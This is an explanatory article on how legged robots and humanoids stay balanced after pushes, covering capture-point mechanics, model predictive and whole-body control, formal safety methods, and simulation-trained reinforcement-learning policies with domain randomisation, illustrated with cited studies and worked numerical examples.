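# How robots keep working when pushed, obstructed or moved to new conditions

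## What it means for a robot to be robust

A robot is robust if it keeps doing its task when something disturbs it or when conditions differ from those its designers expected. Robustness matters most for legged robots and robot arms. A two-legged robot may fall over when shoved unless it responds within a fraction of a second, whereas a wheeled cart rolls a little way and stops. An arm on a fixed base can't fall, but it works by touching objects, which can slip, jam or be in the wrong place.

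No designer can list all of these troubles beforehand. Robots rely instead on feedback, which means measuring what actually happened and correcting for it.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a legged robot operates as a continuous cycle. A computer uses sensor measurements to estimate the robot's state, the quantities that determine how it will move next: its joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its body, and the body's speed and direction of travel. The computer then works out commands, which the motors turn into torques (twisting forces) at the joints. The feet press on the ground, and the body accelerates. The sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again.

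Control engineers say a robot runs in closed loop when its controller acts on the difference between the actual motion and the desired one. This is a form of feedback, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the online companion to a control textbook, defines as an interaction between two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. Here the two systems are the controller and the robot's body. A robot that only replayed a recorded sequence of joint movements would be running in open loop, and nothing would bring it back on course after a push. A closed loop can correct the motion without any information about what disturbed it. A shove from the left and a stone under the left foot may both show up as a tilt to the right, and the same first correction is reasonable for either. This is a large part of why feedback copes with events that nobody modelled. However,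 badly designed feedback can make a stable system unstable, and feedback also lets sensor noise affect the motion.

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. An engineer can write a policy by hand as a set of formulas, but in most recent work on walking it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network controls a robot, usually a simulated one, and each attempt earns a numerical reward, such as points for keeping to the commanded speed minus a penalty for falling. A training algorithm then adjusts the network towards the actions that earned more. Walking policies are small by the standards of current AI. Frey and colleagues put them below 10 million parameters, while vision and language models have billions. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports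 that the network controlling ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, takes 25 microseconds to compute each decision. Robot arms often use far larger policies, including vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction to motions.

Many walking policies use proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, orientation and motion, instead of cameras. Encoders measure the joint angles, and an inertial unit in the body measures rotation and acceleration. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) chose these sensors in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* because they are the most durable and reliable on a legged machine. Cameras and lidar (laser ranging) can't reliably measure how slippery or soft the ground is.

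The parts of the loop run at very different speeds. Frey and colleagues give roughly 200 to 1000 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) for motor control, 50 to 200 Hz for locomotion (including balance and foot placement), and less than 30 Hz for planning, navigation and interpreting the scene. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that runs a language model at about 1 Hz, a planner at 10 Hz, a movement policy at 50 Hz and joint control at 200 Hz. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) runs a 50 Hz policy over a 500 Hz low-level controller. If someone pushes the four-legged robot for a tenth of a second, its joint controller makes about 20 corrections during the push and its movement policy makes about five. The language model will most likely produce no output until the push is over.

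A robot can tolerate a slow upper layer if the fast lower layer keeps it steady between updates, but only up to a point. *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026) tests this limit in simulation. Planning at 34 Hz was enough because the joint controller stabilised the slowly changing posture between plans. At 10 Hz, all three planning methods failed the task under the standard settings, although the robot could still stand with planning at only 5 Hz.

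This layering also means that different parts of the robot handle different problems. In *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026), a visual classifier running at 3.1 Hz picks the skill, such as walking, crawling under a chair or climbing onto a platform, while a 50 Hz policy reacts to local disturbances. A quick recovery from a knock is evidence that the policy works, but not that the classifier will recognise the chair.

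### Four kinds of trouble

Researchers use the word "robust" for at least four problems, and a robot can be good at one of them and helpless at another.

The simplest case is a brief push. Hwangbo and colleagues shoved ANYmal several times while it followed joystick commands, and it kept following them. Such a push is a disturbance (or perturbation), an outside influence that moves the robot, or the objects it is handling, away from the intended motion. Afterward, the robot and the ground are the same as before except for the robot's state, which the controller has to bring back.

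A lasting change in the robot's body or load is harder in one respect, because waiting doesn't help. Every command now has a slightly different effect. Lee and colleagues strapped a 10 kg load, 22.7% of the robot's weight, to an ANYmal robot whose training simulation had never included such a load. The robot still managed steps up to 13.4 cm high. An older controller built on a hand-made physical model could not climb any step with the same load.

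A robot may also face changes in its surroundings or in how they look. The simulator in the same study contained only rigid ground, but the robot later walked through mud, moss and snow. Snow causes two separate problems. It gives way underfoot, which affects any walking robot, and the usual methods of mapping terrain with cameras or lidar fail on it, which affects only robots that depend on such maps. The second problem did not affect ANYmal, because its policy used no maps. A policy that works from camera images may fail when the lighting changes, even if the mechanics of the task are unchanged.

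The load and the snow are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it is used in. A push in the field is not a distribution shift if the simulator applied similar pushes during training.

Finally, something may block the robot's usual way to the goal. Wooden, Malchano and colleagues, in *Autonomous Navigation for BigDog*, fitted a large four-legged robot with a laser scanner and stereo cameras so that it could detect trees and boulders in a forest and steer round them to a goal position. However good its balance, a robot needs a record of its goal that is separate from its current path, and a way to find another path when that one is blocked. These categories overlap (a toe that catches on a kerb has met an obstacle and received a push), but their remedies differ enough to keep them separate.

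### Measuring a push

The force of a push is a poor measure of how hard it is to survive, because a large force that lasts a moment may do less than a moderate one that lasts longer. The more useful quantity is the impulse J, the force F multiplied by the time Δt for which it acts:

J = F × Δt

Its unit is the newton-second (N·s). Dividing by the robot's mass m gives the change in speed:

Δv = J / m

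*Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017) reports the strongest sideways push that a simulated humanoid could take. With a fixed stepping rhythm, the limit was 200 N for 0.1 s, an impulse of 20 N·s. When the controller could also change the timing of its steps, the limit rose to 390 N for 0.3 s, or 117 N·s. The impulse grew nearly sixfold, although the force slightly less than doubled, because the push also lasted three times as long.

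The same impulse changes a light robot's speed more than a heavy one's. The payload figures from Lee and colleagues imply that the ANYmal weighs about 44 kg, so an impulse of 20 N·s would change its speed by about 0.45 m/s. A 15 kg robot would gain 1.3 m/s, roughly walking pace. These calculations assume a free body pushed through its centre of mass. A push away from the centre of mass also turns the body, and a push as long as 0.3 s gives the robot time to press back with its feet, so two pushes of equal impulse may not be equally hard to withstand.

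Robustness can be defined as the range of disturbances after which the task still succeeds. *Learning Control Policies for Fall prevention and safety in bipedal locomotion* (2022) uses a version of this for walking, called the "stability region", which is the range of outside pushes from which the policy can return to a steady gait without a fall. A single number can't describe this range well because the limit can depend on the direction of the push. In simulation, the Atlas humanoid in *Imprecise dynamic walking with time-projection control* (2018) recovered from about 200 N·s forwards or backwards but only about 60 N·s sideways. If the simulated robot had the 150 kg mass that Kim and Wensing (2017) give for the real one in *Design of Dynamic Legged Robots*, those pushes would change its velocity by about 1.3 m/s and 0.4 m/s. Sideways pushes are harder to recover from partly because one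 leg can't step through the other.

A robot's ability to recover from a push also depends on when the push comes. In *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022), this dependence was strong for a simulated four-legged robot bounding in place. The feet on the ground at the moment of impact determine how much the robot can change its motion before the next set of feet lands. *Enhancing Model-Based Step Adaptation for Push Recovery through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maps the largest push that a robot walking forwards at 0.3 m/s can recover from, by direction and by moment in the walking cycle. Walking forwards shifts the whole map towards backward pushes, because the robot's momentum cancels part of them.

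The range also depends on the task, because the task determines what counts as success. For example, the leaning robot stood safely with five plans a second but could not complete its reach with ten. A humanoid that staggers two metres sideways and stays upright has passed a test of balance, but it has probably failed if its task was to carry a tray of glasses through a doorway.

### From static walkers to trained policies

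The first walking machines moved their legs through fixed patterns set by mechanical linkages and could not adapt to the ground. Computer control arrived in 1977, when Robert McGhee's group at Ohio State University built a six-legged machine with 18 electric motors. It covered several yards a minute, according to Raibert's *Legged Robots* (1986). It was a "static crawler", which always kept its centre of mass above the area between its supporting feet and moved slowly enough that its momentum hardly mattered. In the early 1980s, Raibert's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately gave up that safety by building a machine with a single leg, which had to keep hopping to stay up. Its controller had three parts: one regulated the height of the hops, another set the forward speed by choosing where the foot would land, and the last kept the body upright with torque at the hip. Each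 part ignored the other two and treated their side effects as disturbances. The programs for these running machines repeated every 8 milliseconds, or 125 times a second, which is within today's range for locomotion. The hopper kept its balance when disturbed, largely because of how it placed its foot. Later work made this idea exact as the capture point, the spot where a robot must step to come to rest.

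BigDog took these ideas outdoors. *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*, by Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues, describes a 109 kg machine with a petrol-type engine, hydraulic legs and about 50 sensors. A person steered it by radio, while the onboard computer moved the legs and reacted to disturbances. It once hiked 10 km without stopping, but it could not get up after a fall. Hwangbo and colleagues write that highly trained engineers spent months tuning controllers of this kind for each new robot or manoeuvre. They instead trained ANYmal's policies in a simulator that ran about a thousand times faster than real time. Each training session took at most eleven hours on one personal computer, and one of the resulting policies got the robot back on its feet after a fall. Training in simulation has since become the usual way to make walking controllers, helped by techniques such as domain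 randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics so that the policy works across a range of conditions. But it has not brought proof of safety. Frey and colleagues see a substantial gap between what legged robots can do in practice and the behaviour for which anyone can give a formal safety guarantee.

### Why the motors mattered

Better software would have achieved much less on legs driven by the motors of a factory arm. Those arms usually combine a small, fast motor with a high gear ratio, which gives strength and precision. But gearing multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the leg, by the square of the ratio, so a 100:1 gearbox makes it 10,000 times larger. Such a leg hits the ground as if it were very heavy. Kim and Wensing point out that control can't correct this, because the impact is over before the motor can respond.

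Wensing, Wang and colleagues, in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, work out the size of the effect in a simple model of a leg. Leaving out a small term for gravity, the peak force at landing is

F = v × √(k × mₑ)

where v is the landing speed, k the stiffness of the contact between foot and ground, and mₑ the effective mass at the foot. With no rotor inertia, mₑ is the mass of the leg alone. With a very large one the joint is in effect locked, and mₑ becomes the mass of the leg and body together. For values close to those of the MIT Cheetah, a running robot (a 3 kg leg, a 32 kg body, a landing speed of 1 m/s on hard ground), the formula gives about 1,700 N in the first case and 5,900 N in the second.

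One remedy is a spring between the gearbox and the leg. It softens the blow but slows the robot's control of force. In the same model, a spring like the one in StarlETH, another four-legged robot, cut the frequency up to which the leg responds well from about 80 Hz to 13.5 Hz. The MIT Cheetah instead uses a wide, flat motor with strong torque and only light gearing. This makes the joint backdrivable, meaning that a force on the foot can turn the motor, so the leg gives way when struck. The motor's torque is also nearly proportional to its current, so the robot can control how hard it presses on the ground without a force sensor in the foot. Frey and colleagues credit this design with a boom in four-legged and humanoid robots, including those made by the Chinese company Unitree.

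Simple motors also make training in simulation easier, because engineers can describe them with fairly simple equations. ANYmal has springs in its joints, and Hwangbo and colleagues found the existing equations for such joints too inaccurate to train a good policy, so they had to record the real motors at work and train a second neural network to imitate them in the simulator.

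## Recovering balance with a physical model

Backdrivable motors let a robot control how hard its feet press on the ground. After a push, the robot also needs a rule for where to press and when to move a foot instead. Engineers can derive this rule from the mechanics of a falling body, without any training.

### The pendulum and the capture point

Picture the robot as one mass m on top of a weightless leg, like a broom balanced upright on a hand, and suppose the leg keeps the mass at a constant height h. Let x be the horizontal position of the mass. Let p be the position of the centre of pressure, the point under the foot where the ground's upward force acts on average. Because the height stays constant, the ground pushes up with exactly the robot's weight, mg. If the body isn't starting to rotate, the ground's total force also points along the line from p to the mass. Its horizontal part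 is therefore mg(x − p)/h, and dividing by m gives the acceleration:

ẍ = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/h)

In the linear inverted pendulum model, the further the robot's mass is from the centre of pressure, the faster it accelerates away, so a small lean turns into a fall.

Position alone doesn't determine whether the robot will fall, because a mass that is ahead of the foot may already be moving back. The capture point ξ combines position and speed:

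ξ = x + ẋ/ω

Differentiating this and substituting the pendulum equation gives two simple rules:

ξ̇ = ω(ξ − p)

ẋ = ω(ξ − x)

The mass always moves towards the capture point (the second rule), and the capture point moves away from the centre of pressure (the first). If the robot puts its centre of pressure exactly on the capture point, the point stays still and the mass coasts to rest above it. If the robot presses a little beyond the capture point, the point moves back. A robot can therefore stop without taking a step as long as the capture point lies within the area its feet cover.

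Pratt, Carff and colleagues introduced the capture point in *Capture Point* (2006), and Hof reached the same idea independently under the name "extrapolated center of mass", according to *Dynamic Walking* (2020). Koolen, de Boer and colleagues extended it to robots that need to step in *Capturability-based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion* (2012). They call a state N-step capturable if the robot can stop from it in at most N steps without falling. This is stricter than viability, the older concept it came from, because a robot that could run forever but never stop would be viable but not capturable. Capture points are very hard to compute for legged machines in general, as *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* points out, so most controllers of this kind use the pendulum model or something close to it.

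### Two pushes worked through

A 35 kg humanoid is standing still, with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground and its toes 12 cm ahead of that point. A push from behind of 150 N for 0.1 s gives it an impulse of 15 N·s, so it gains 15/35 = 0.43 m/s. With h = 0.7 m, ω is 3.74 per second, and the capture point moves forward by 0.43/3.74 = 0.11 m. That is just inside the toes, so the robot can stop by shifting pressure to the front of its feet.

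This calculation treats the push as a single instantaneous blow. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) includes the push force F in the equation of motion:

ξ̇ = ω(ξ − p) + F/(mω)

In this version, the robot's reaction time matters. The capture point would end up 14 cm ahead, past the toes, if the centre of pressure stayed where it was for the whole 0.1 s, but only about 8 cm ahead if the robot moved the pressure to its toes at once.

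If the force doubles to 300 N, the robot gains 0.86 m/s and the capture point moves 23 cm, far beyond the toes. Even an immediate reaction at the ankles makes little difference. The gap between the toes and the capture point then doubles every 0.19 s, so the robot must step quickly. If the foot lands 0.3 s after the push, it has to reach a point about 45 cm ahead.

The largest impulse that a standing robot can absorb without a step follows from the same equations. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives it as

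J = m × √(g/h) × d

where d is the distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the foot, measured along the ground. For the example robot this is 15.7 N·s. A heavier robot or one with longer feet can take more, and a taller one less.

### Ankles, hips, steps and hands

Ankle torque is enough to recover from a small push. In the example, moving the center of pressure 12 cm forward takes 41 N·m, shared between the two ankles. Any more torque would tip the feet onto their front edges.

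To recover from a somewhat larger push, the robot has to bend sharply at the hips or swing its arms. This rotates its body, so the ground's force no longer has to pass through the centre of mass, and the horizontal force can exceed what pressure at the toes alone would give. However, the robot eventually has to stop the rotation, and stopping it has the opposite effect. Accelerating the body upwards also helps for a moment, because the feet press harder on the ground. Schuller, Mesesan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Three-Dimensional Divergent Component of Motion*, show that upward acceleration is the only response that helps when the feet are about to slip, since neither rotating nor stepping raises the friction limit.

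Stepping has no such time limit, and the robot can keep stepping as long as the terrain and its legs allow. One step is enough if the swinging foot can reach the capture point in time.

Schuller and colleagues measured in simulation how much each response helps a robot recover its balance. Their robot, TORO, is 1.74 m tall and weighs 79 kg. They pushed it at the hip for 0.1 s from 24 directions while it walked on the spot. It recovered from 13.5 N·s on average using its ankles alone. Adding step adjustments raised this to 20.2 N·s, adding hip and height movements instead raised it to 20.3 N·s, and combining all of them raised it to 25.2 N·s. Step adjustments might have added more if the push had come earlier, because the robot had only about 0.35 s left to redirect its swinging foot when the push ended.

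In another test, the real TORO stood on uneven ground with stepping switched off. A person pushed it from the front with an impulse of 33.4 N·s, enough to change its speed by 0.42 m/s, about the same as the first push in the worked example. The capture point left the region that the ankles could handle, and the robot recovered by rotating its body.

A robot need not use its recovery strategies in order of the push size they can handle. Schuller and colleagues cite studies showing that people start to step early in a recovery, although engineers have traditionally treated stepping as a last resort. Their walking controller also adjusts the step as far as it can before using the hips, because a step doesn't have to be undone afterwards.

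### Bracing against a wall

*Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (McCrory, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid called Alex that can put a hand on a wall when it loses its balance, as people do. A depth camera on Alex's head detects flat surfaces 30 times a second. Planning starts when the capture point is 3 cm from where it should be while standing, or 4.5 cm while walking. For each possible hand contact, the planner predicts when the hand will arrive and how far the capture point will have moved by then. It adds about 1.6 cm for the jump caused by the hand's impact, then calculates how much further the robot could shift its centre of pressure. With a hand on a wall, the robot can shift it well beyond the area of its feet.

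The last calculation is the slow step. Solving it by conventional optimisation made planning take 388 ms, long enough for an uncorrected capture-point error to more than quadruple in the worked example above. McCrory and colleagues therefore trained five small neural networks, one for each combination of hands and feet in contact, to reproduce the optimiser's answers. The networks' typical errors are 0.9 to 2.6 cm, and planning with them takes 9.7 ms. They replace only this calculation, and the pendulum equations still predict the motion.

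In simulation, the team searched for the largest forward push that Alex could survive:

| Scenario | No hands (N·s) | Nearest reachable surface (N·s) | Planned contact (N·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 15.6 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Walking sideways | 17.7 | 36.4 | 42.3 |
| Walking backwards | 23.0 | 26.6 | 32.1 |

When a robot is standing or walking sideways, most of the benefit comes from using a hand at all. Choosing carefully where to place the hand adds 14 to 21% over using the nearest surface.

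The tests on the real robot measured recovery time instead. In one test, Alex stood with a wall in front of it and a slanted surface at its side. Over ten pushes, using the planned contact on the wall cut average recovery time by 57% compared with using the slanted surface, which was nearer. When only the wall was available, placing the hand about 12 cm higher cut recovery time by 29%. When Alex was walking beside a wall, it regained stability in 316 ms using its hand and 384 ms without it, an 18% reduction.

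The walking result is the weakest. It rests on 12 pushes of random timing and direction, and nobody could measure their force directly. Alex also recovered without bracing, so these trials don't show that bracing prevented a fall. The hand touched the wall for only about 55 ms. After it left the wall, the capture-point error stayed at around 3 cm until it matched the error in the trials without bracing. McCrory and colleagues suspect that the momentum of the moving arm, which their plan left out, caused this. They were surprised that the impact of the hand often helped recovery more than the support that followed. Bracing also carries a risk, because a depth image shows where a surface is but not whether it will bear a robot's weight.

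### From a plan to joint torques

The pendulum model gives a target for the whole body, but a humanoid has to meet it using about 30 joints. Most model-based controllers do this in two stages. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a simplified model to plan forces and footholds a short time ahead. The robot carries out the start of the plan, measures its state, and plans again. Whole-body control then uses a detailed model of every joint to find the torques that will produce the planned forces.

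A recent example comes from Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*. Their planner treats the robot as a single rigid block with two feet pushing on it, so it accounts for the body's tilt as well as its position. Every 10 ms it plans the next 50 ms in ten slices. For each slice it chooses the force and twisting moment at each foot, and the velocity of the swinging foot. It looks for the choice with the lowest total cost, which adds up the squared errors in posture, position and speed, and also penalises large forces, misplaced feet and abrupt changes of command. The plan has to respect several limits:

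- A foot can push on the ground but can't pull.
- The horizontal force must stay below the friction limit, or the foot slides.
- The centre of pressure must stay inside the sole, or the foot tips.
- The next foothold must lie within a box around its nominal position.

The solver, an iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR), starts from a guess at the motion. It approximates the physics near that guess with linear equations and the cost function with a quadratic one, works backwards from the end of the plan to find the best correction, and repeats. It treats most of the limits as penalties that rise steeply near the boundary, so a plan can still break one slightly.

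The whole-body controller runs 500 times a second and applies the contact limits strictly. It first works out joint accelerations for a list of tasks in order of priority, so that a less important task, such as an arm posture, can't disturb a more important one. It then adjusts the planned forces and the body's acceleration until they satisfy the full equations of motion. The joint torques follow:

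τ = M q̈ + η − JᵀF

Here q̈ stands for the accelerations, M for the masses and inertias, η for gravity and effects of speed, and JᵀF for the contribution of the contact forces F (J is a matrix here, not an impulse). This stage takes under 0.2 ms, but it can't move a footstep. If the planner hasn't changed the step, the robot can use only its ankles and hips to recover balance.

The limits on contact and torque determine the largest push a robot can withstand. In the worked example, moving the pressure to the toes takes a horizontal force equal to 17% of the robot's weight, so a friction coefficient of 0.17 is enough. The 45 cm step needs a coefficient of about 0.32 when the foot lands. On a more slippery floor, the foot would slide however strong the motors were.

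A robot's motors can also reach their torque limits. *Propeller-Assisted Robust 3D Hopping Robot with Hierarchical Force Allocation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3.75 kg one-legged robot whose controller computes the leg force needed to level the body, within the limits of friction and the leg motors. Three small propellers supply what the leg cannot. The robot controls its horizontal motion through foot placement, using a rule much like the one Raibert used for his hopper. In an outdoor test, a shove sent the robot off at about 1.4 m/s, and it returned to its commanded speed within three hops.

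Li and colleagues tested their controller only in simulation, on a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid walking at 0.1 m/s. They pushed its torso for 0.12 s at one fixed moment and raised the force until some part other than a foot touched the ground. The limits, with approximate impulses in brackets, were 245 N (29 N·s) forwards, 205 N (25 N·s) backwards, 175 N (21 N·s) from left to right and 80 N (10 N·s) from right to left. The forward limit is close to the second push in the worked example, and the simulated robot did respond by stepping. The 80 N limit was also the weakest push in the series.

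They attribute the forward limit to how little the robot can slow itself within the available stepping horizon. They say the sideways limits differ because the left foot was on the ground, so a push to the right drove the body towards the supporting leg, which could resist it directly, while a push to the left drove it away. This seems inconsistent with the geometry if left and right are the robot's own, because a push to the right moves the body away from its left foot. A more likely explanation is that the free right leg can step out to the right but would have to cross the left leg to step left. In the rightward test, the body moved 34 cm before it recovered, which is too far for foot pressure alone. Under either explanation, the two sideways limits should roughly swap when the right foot is on the ground instead.

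The planner received the exact force of each push as an input, which is a larger concern because a real robot would have to estimate that force or work without it. TORO worked without it, since Schuller and colleagues estimated the force only for their later analysis.

### Where the models fail

Every model in this section leaves something out. The pendulum keeps its mass at a fixed height. *Dynamic Walking* calls this the model's largest constraint, and it led to versions with a variable height. The rigid block has no swinging limbs, which may explain the error after Alex let go of the wall. Schuller and colleagues add that walking controllers commonly ignore friction when setting limits on ankle torque.

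Unexpected contact is a more serious problem. The planner assumes a schedule of which foot will be on the ground at each moment. In the controller by Li and colleagues, a separate module sets that schedule, so the robot can change where its next foot lands but not when. Yet in the test described earlier, adjusting step timing raised the survivable impulse nearly sixfold. If a toe hits a kerb or the ground gives way, the schedule is wrong, and the foot may have nothing to push against. A detailed enough model might cover such cases, but the robot has to solve it in a few milliseconds. Frey and colleagues argue that this need for speed keeps the models simple, which limits how well the controllers cope with uncertain contacts. Engineers have added hand-written reflexes to compensate.

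Computing time is tight even with the simple models. Li and colleagues' planner took an average of 8.9 ms of the 10 ms available on a desktop processor. During pushes, some solutions took 13.6 ms, so new plans arrived late.

Defenders of the approach reply that its limits can be analysed. Li and colleagues argue that engineers can trace each reaction to particular terms in the model, and that a new robot needs new parameters but no new training. Schuller and colleagues propose using their geometry afterwards to explain why a robot reacted as it did, even if a learned policy was in control. This seems an advantage for anyone who has to find out why a robot fell. But it doesn't make the robot harder to push over, and the puzzle about the G1's sideways limits suggests that people can misread even a transparent model.

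### How far the guarantees reach

A physical model also makes it possible to prove things about a controller. The simplest proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling. For a standing robot whose capture point should rest at ξ₀, half the squared error will do:

V = ½(ξ − ξ₀)²

V̇ = ω(ξ − ξ₀)(ξ − p)

V falls whenever the centre of pressure is on the far side of the capture point from the target. If the foot extends far enough to put the centre of pressure there, the pendulum is certain to recover. TORO's controller runs a similar check every cycle, and also uses the hips when the ankles alone can't reduce the error at or above a minimum rate.

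A control barrier function B defines a safe region instead of a target. It is positive in safe states, and the controller may choose only actions that keep Ḃ ≥ −αB for some positive constant α. B can then shrink towards zero but never cross it. Frey and colleagues report that engineers have used this method to help two-legged robots navigate.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the most thorough of these methods. It works backwards from failure states to find every state from which the robot can still avoid them, even if a disturbance of limited size acts in the worst possible way. This is usually computed on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The rigid-block model of the G1 has 18 variables, so a grid with ten points for each would have 10¹⁸ points. In practice, researchers apply the method to much smaller models. Frey and colleagues cite a case in which it reduced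 the safety violations of a four-legged robot with learned navigation, though this does not amount to a guarantee for the whole robot.

These proofs hold only for the model and for disturbances within the assumed bounds. Frey and colleagues attribute much of the gap between proof and practice to the difficulty of defining a safe state when the robot can't observe everything that affects safety. For instance, whether a posture is safe depends on how slippery the floor is, which a robot may detect only when its foot slides.

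## Training balance in simulation and moving it to hardware

A controller built on a physical model works well when the feet touch the ground roughly where and when the model predicts. Reinforcement learning prepares a policy for unexpected contacts by letting a simulated robot trip, slip and fall many thousands of times. The robot can then respond to a push without computing a plan.

Almost all of the training has to happen in simulation. Bao, Peng and Zhou estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) that learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions. On a real robot, that would mean months of continuous running, heavy wear and someone always on hand to pick the machine up. But a policy trained in simulation learns to balance under physics that never quite match the robot's, so it performs worse on the physical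 machine. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

### The standard recipe

In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a walking policy for Unitree's four-legged Go1 robot by running 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card. Training took about three hours. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy receives 48 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the angles and speeds of the joints, the commanded velocity, and its own previous output. It returns 12 numbers, one for each motor.

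Those 12 numbers are target joint angles. A simple controller at each joint converts the target into a torque:

τ = kₚ(q* − q) − k_d q̇

Here q* is the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the joint's speed. The joint behaves like a spring with a damper. With the gains used for the Go1 (kₚ = 20, k_d = 0.5), a stationary joint 0.1 radians (about 6°) from its target is pulled back with 2 N·m of torque. Frey and colleagues note that position targets make exploration easier during training than direct torque commands do. An untrained Go1 policy makes the robot wobble around a standing pose rather than swing its legs widely.

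The main part of the reward is for following the commanded velocity v*:

r = 5 × exp(−|v* − v|)

This reward is 5 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls towards zero as the error grows. A similar term covers turning. These two terms alone would allow many ugly or destructive gaits, so Dowdy and Chagas Vaz add three more rewards and 14 penalties. Some of the penalties address earlier failures. They added a large penalty for reaching a joint's limit because previous policies briefly hit the limits, and the penalty for touching the ground with the calves stopped the robot from scraping them when it walked backwards.

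The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Along with the policy, it trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the robot will collect from its current state. Each step of delay typically multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward 1.4 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. The next few seconds therefore matter most, which suits tasks like recovering from a push.

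After each batch of practice, PPO compares what the robot collected with what the critic predicted. The difference is the advantage A of the action taken. If A is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the policy should choose it more often. Let ρ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

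where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is usually about 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that update. The limit is useful because the data came from the old policy, and they are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently.

Pushes are simple to add to training in simulation. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz reset the simulated robot's velocity every 10 to 15 seconds to a random value of up to 1 m/s along each axis. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) applied forces of 50 to 300 N for 0.1 to 0.2 s to the torso of a simulated Unitree H1-2 humanoid.

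Most teams also use a curriculum, which starts with easy conditions and makes them harder, because a robot that faces full difficulty from the start can learn the wrong behavior. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a humanoid to copy human jumps and found that it often learned to stay on the ground, because that avoided the penalties for landing badly. They ended each attempt when the robot strayed too far from the reference motion, and gradually tightened this limit from 1.5 m to 0.3 m. Poddar and colleagues gave their simulated humanoid motors ten times as strong as the real ones, so that it could learn to push itself off the floor with its hands, and then reduced their strength to realistic values. They also had the simulator knock the robot over each time it stood up.

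On the real Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked the body three times, harder each time. The robot stumbled but didn't fall. They did not measure the force and used the robot's change in velocity as a rough guide. They also say their policy recovers from large disturbances better than Unitree's built-in controller, but they only report kicking the robot while it was using their own policy.

Much of this approach goes back to a 2019 study of the ANYmal robot by Hwangbo and colleagues. Their walking policy ran on the real robot for five minutes without failing. Under random speed commands, its average speed error was 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best model-based controller available for that robot. It also used about 30% less torque than that controller.

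### Varying the physics

Nobody knows the exact friction of the next floor or the exact strength of a worn motor. Domain randomisation therefore gives each simulated robot slightly different physics. Write μ for one set of physical parameters, p(μ) for the distribution the engineers draw it from, and J(π, μ) for the total reward that policy π can expect under those parameters. Training then looks for

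max over π of E[J(π, μ)], with μ drawn from p(μ)

*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained the Go2, another four-legged Unitree robot, with friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5, motor strengths from 80% to 120% of the nominal value and delays of up to 20 ms. Poddar and colleagues used wider ranges for the humanoid, with friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6 and delays from 10 to 40 ms.

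The best average can be an unimpressive policy. Suppose a robot gets a shove on a floor that is either grippy or slippery, and can respond in one of three ways, with these invented returns:

| Response | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long, firm step | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| A flat, sliding step | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| Crouch and shuffle | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If both floors are equally common and the robot can't tell them apart, crouching and shuffling gives the highest average score. The robot then moves cautiously on both floors and does worse on each than a specialist, which would score 10 on the grippy floor or 8 on the slippery one. Frey and colleagues describe this trade-off when they write that domain randomisation makes policies more resilient but less optimal. Gao and colleagues avoid relying on it for agile movements because it can make policies too conservative.

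The result also depends on how often each floor appears in training. If only one floor in ten is slippery, the long step averages 8 and beats the shuffle. Training would then produce a robot that does very well on most floors and falls on every slippery one. This matters because engineers usually choose the ranges in p(μ) by judgement and rarely know how often a real robot will meet each condition.

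### Training against an adversary

Worst-case training removes the dependence on frequency. It looks for

max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ)

where δ is any disturbance within a set limit. In the example it chooses the shuffle however rare slippery floors are, because 6 is the best return the robot can be sure of. When slippery floors are rare, this costs two points on average compared with the long step.

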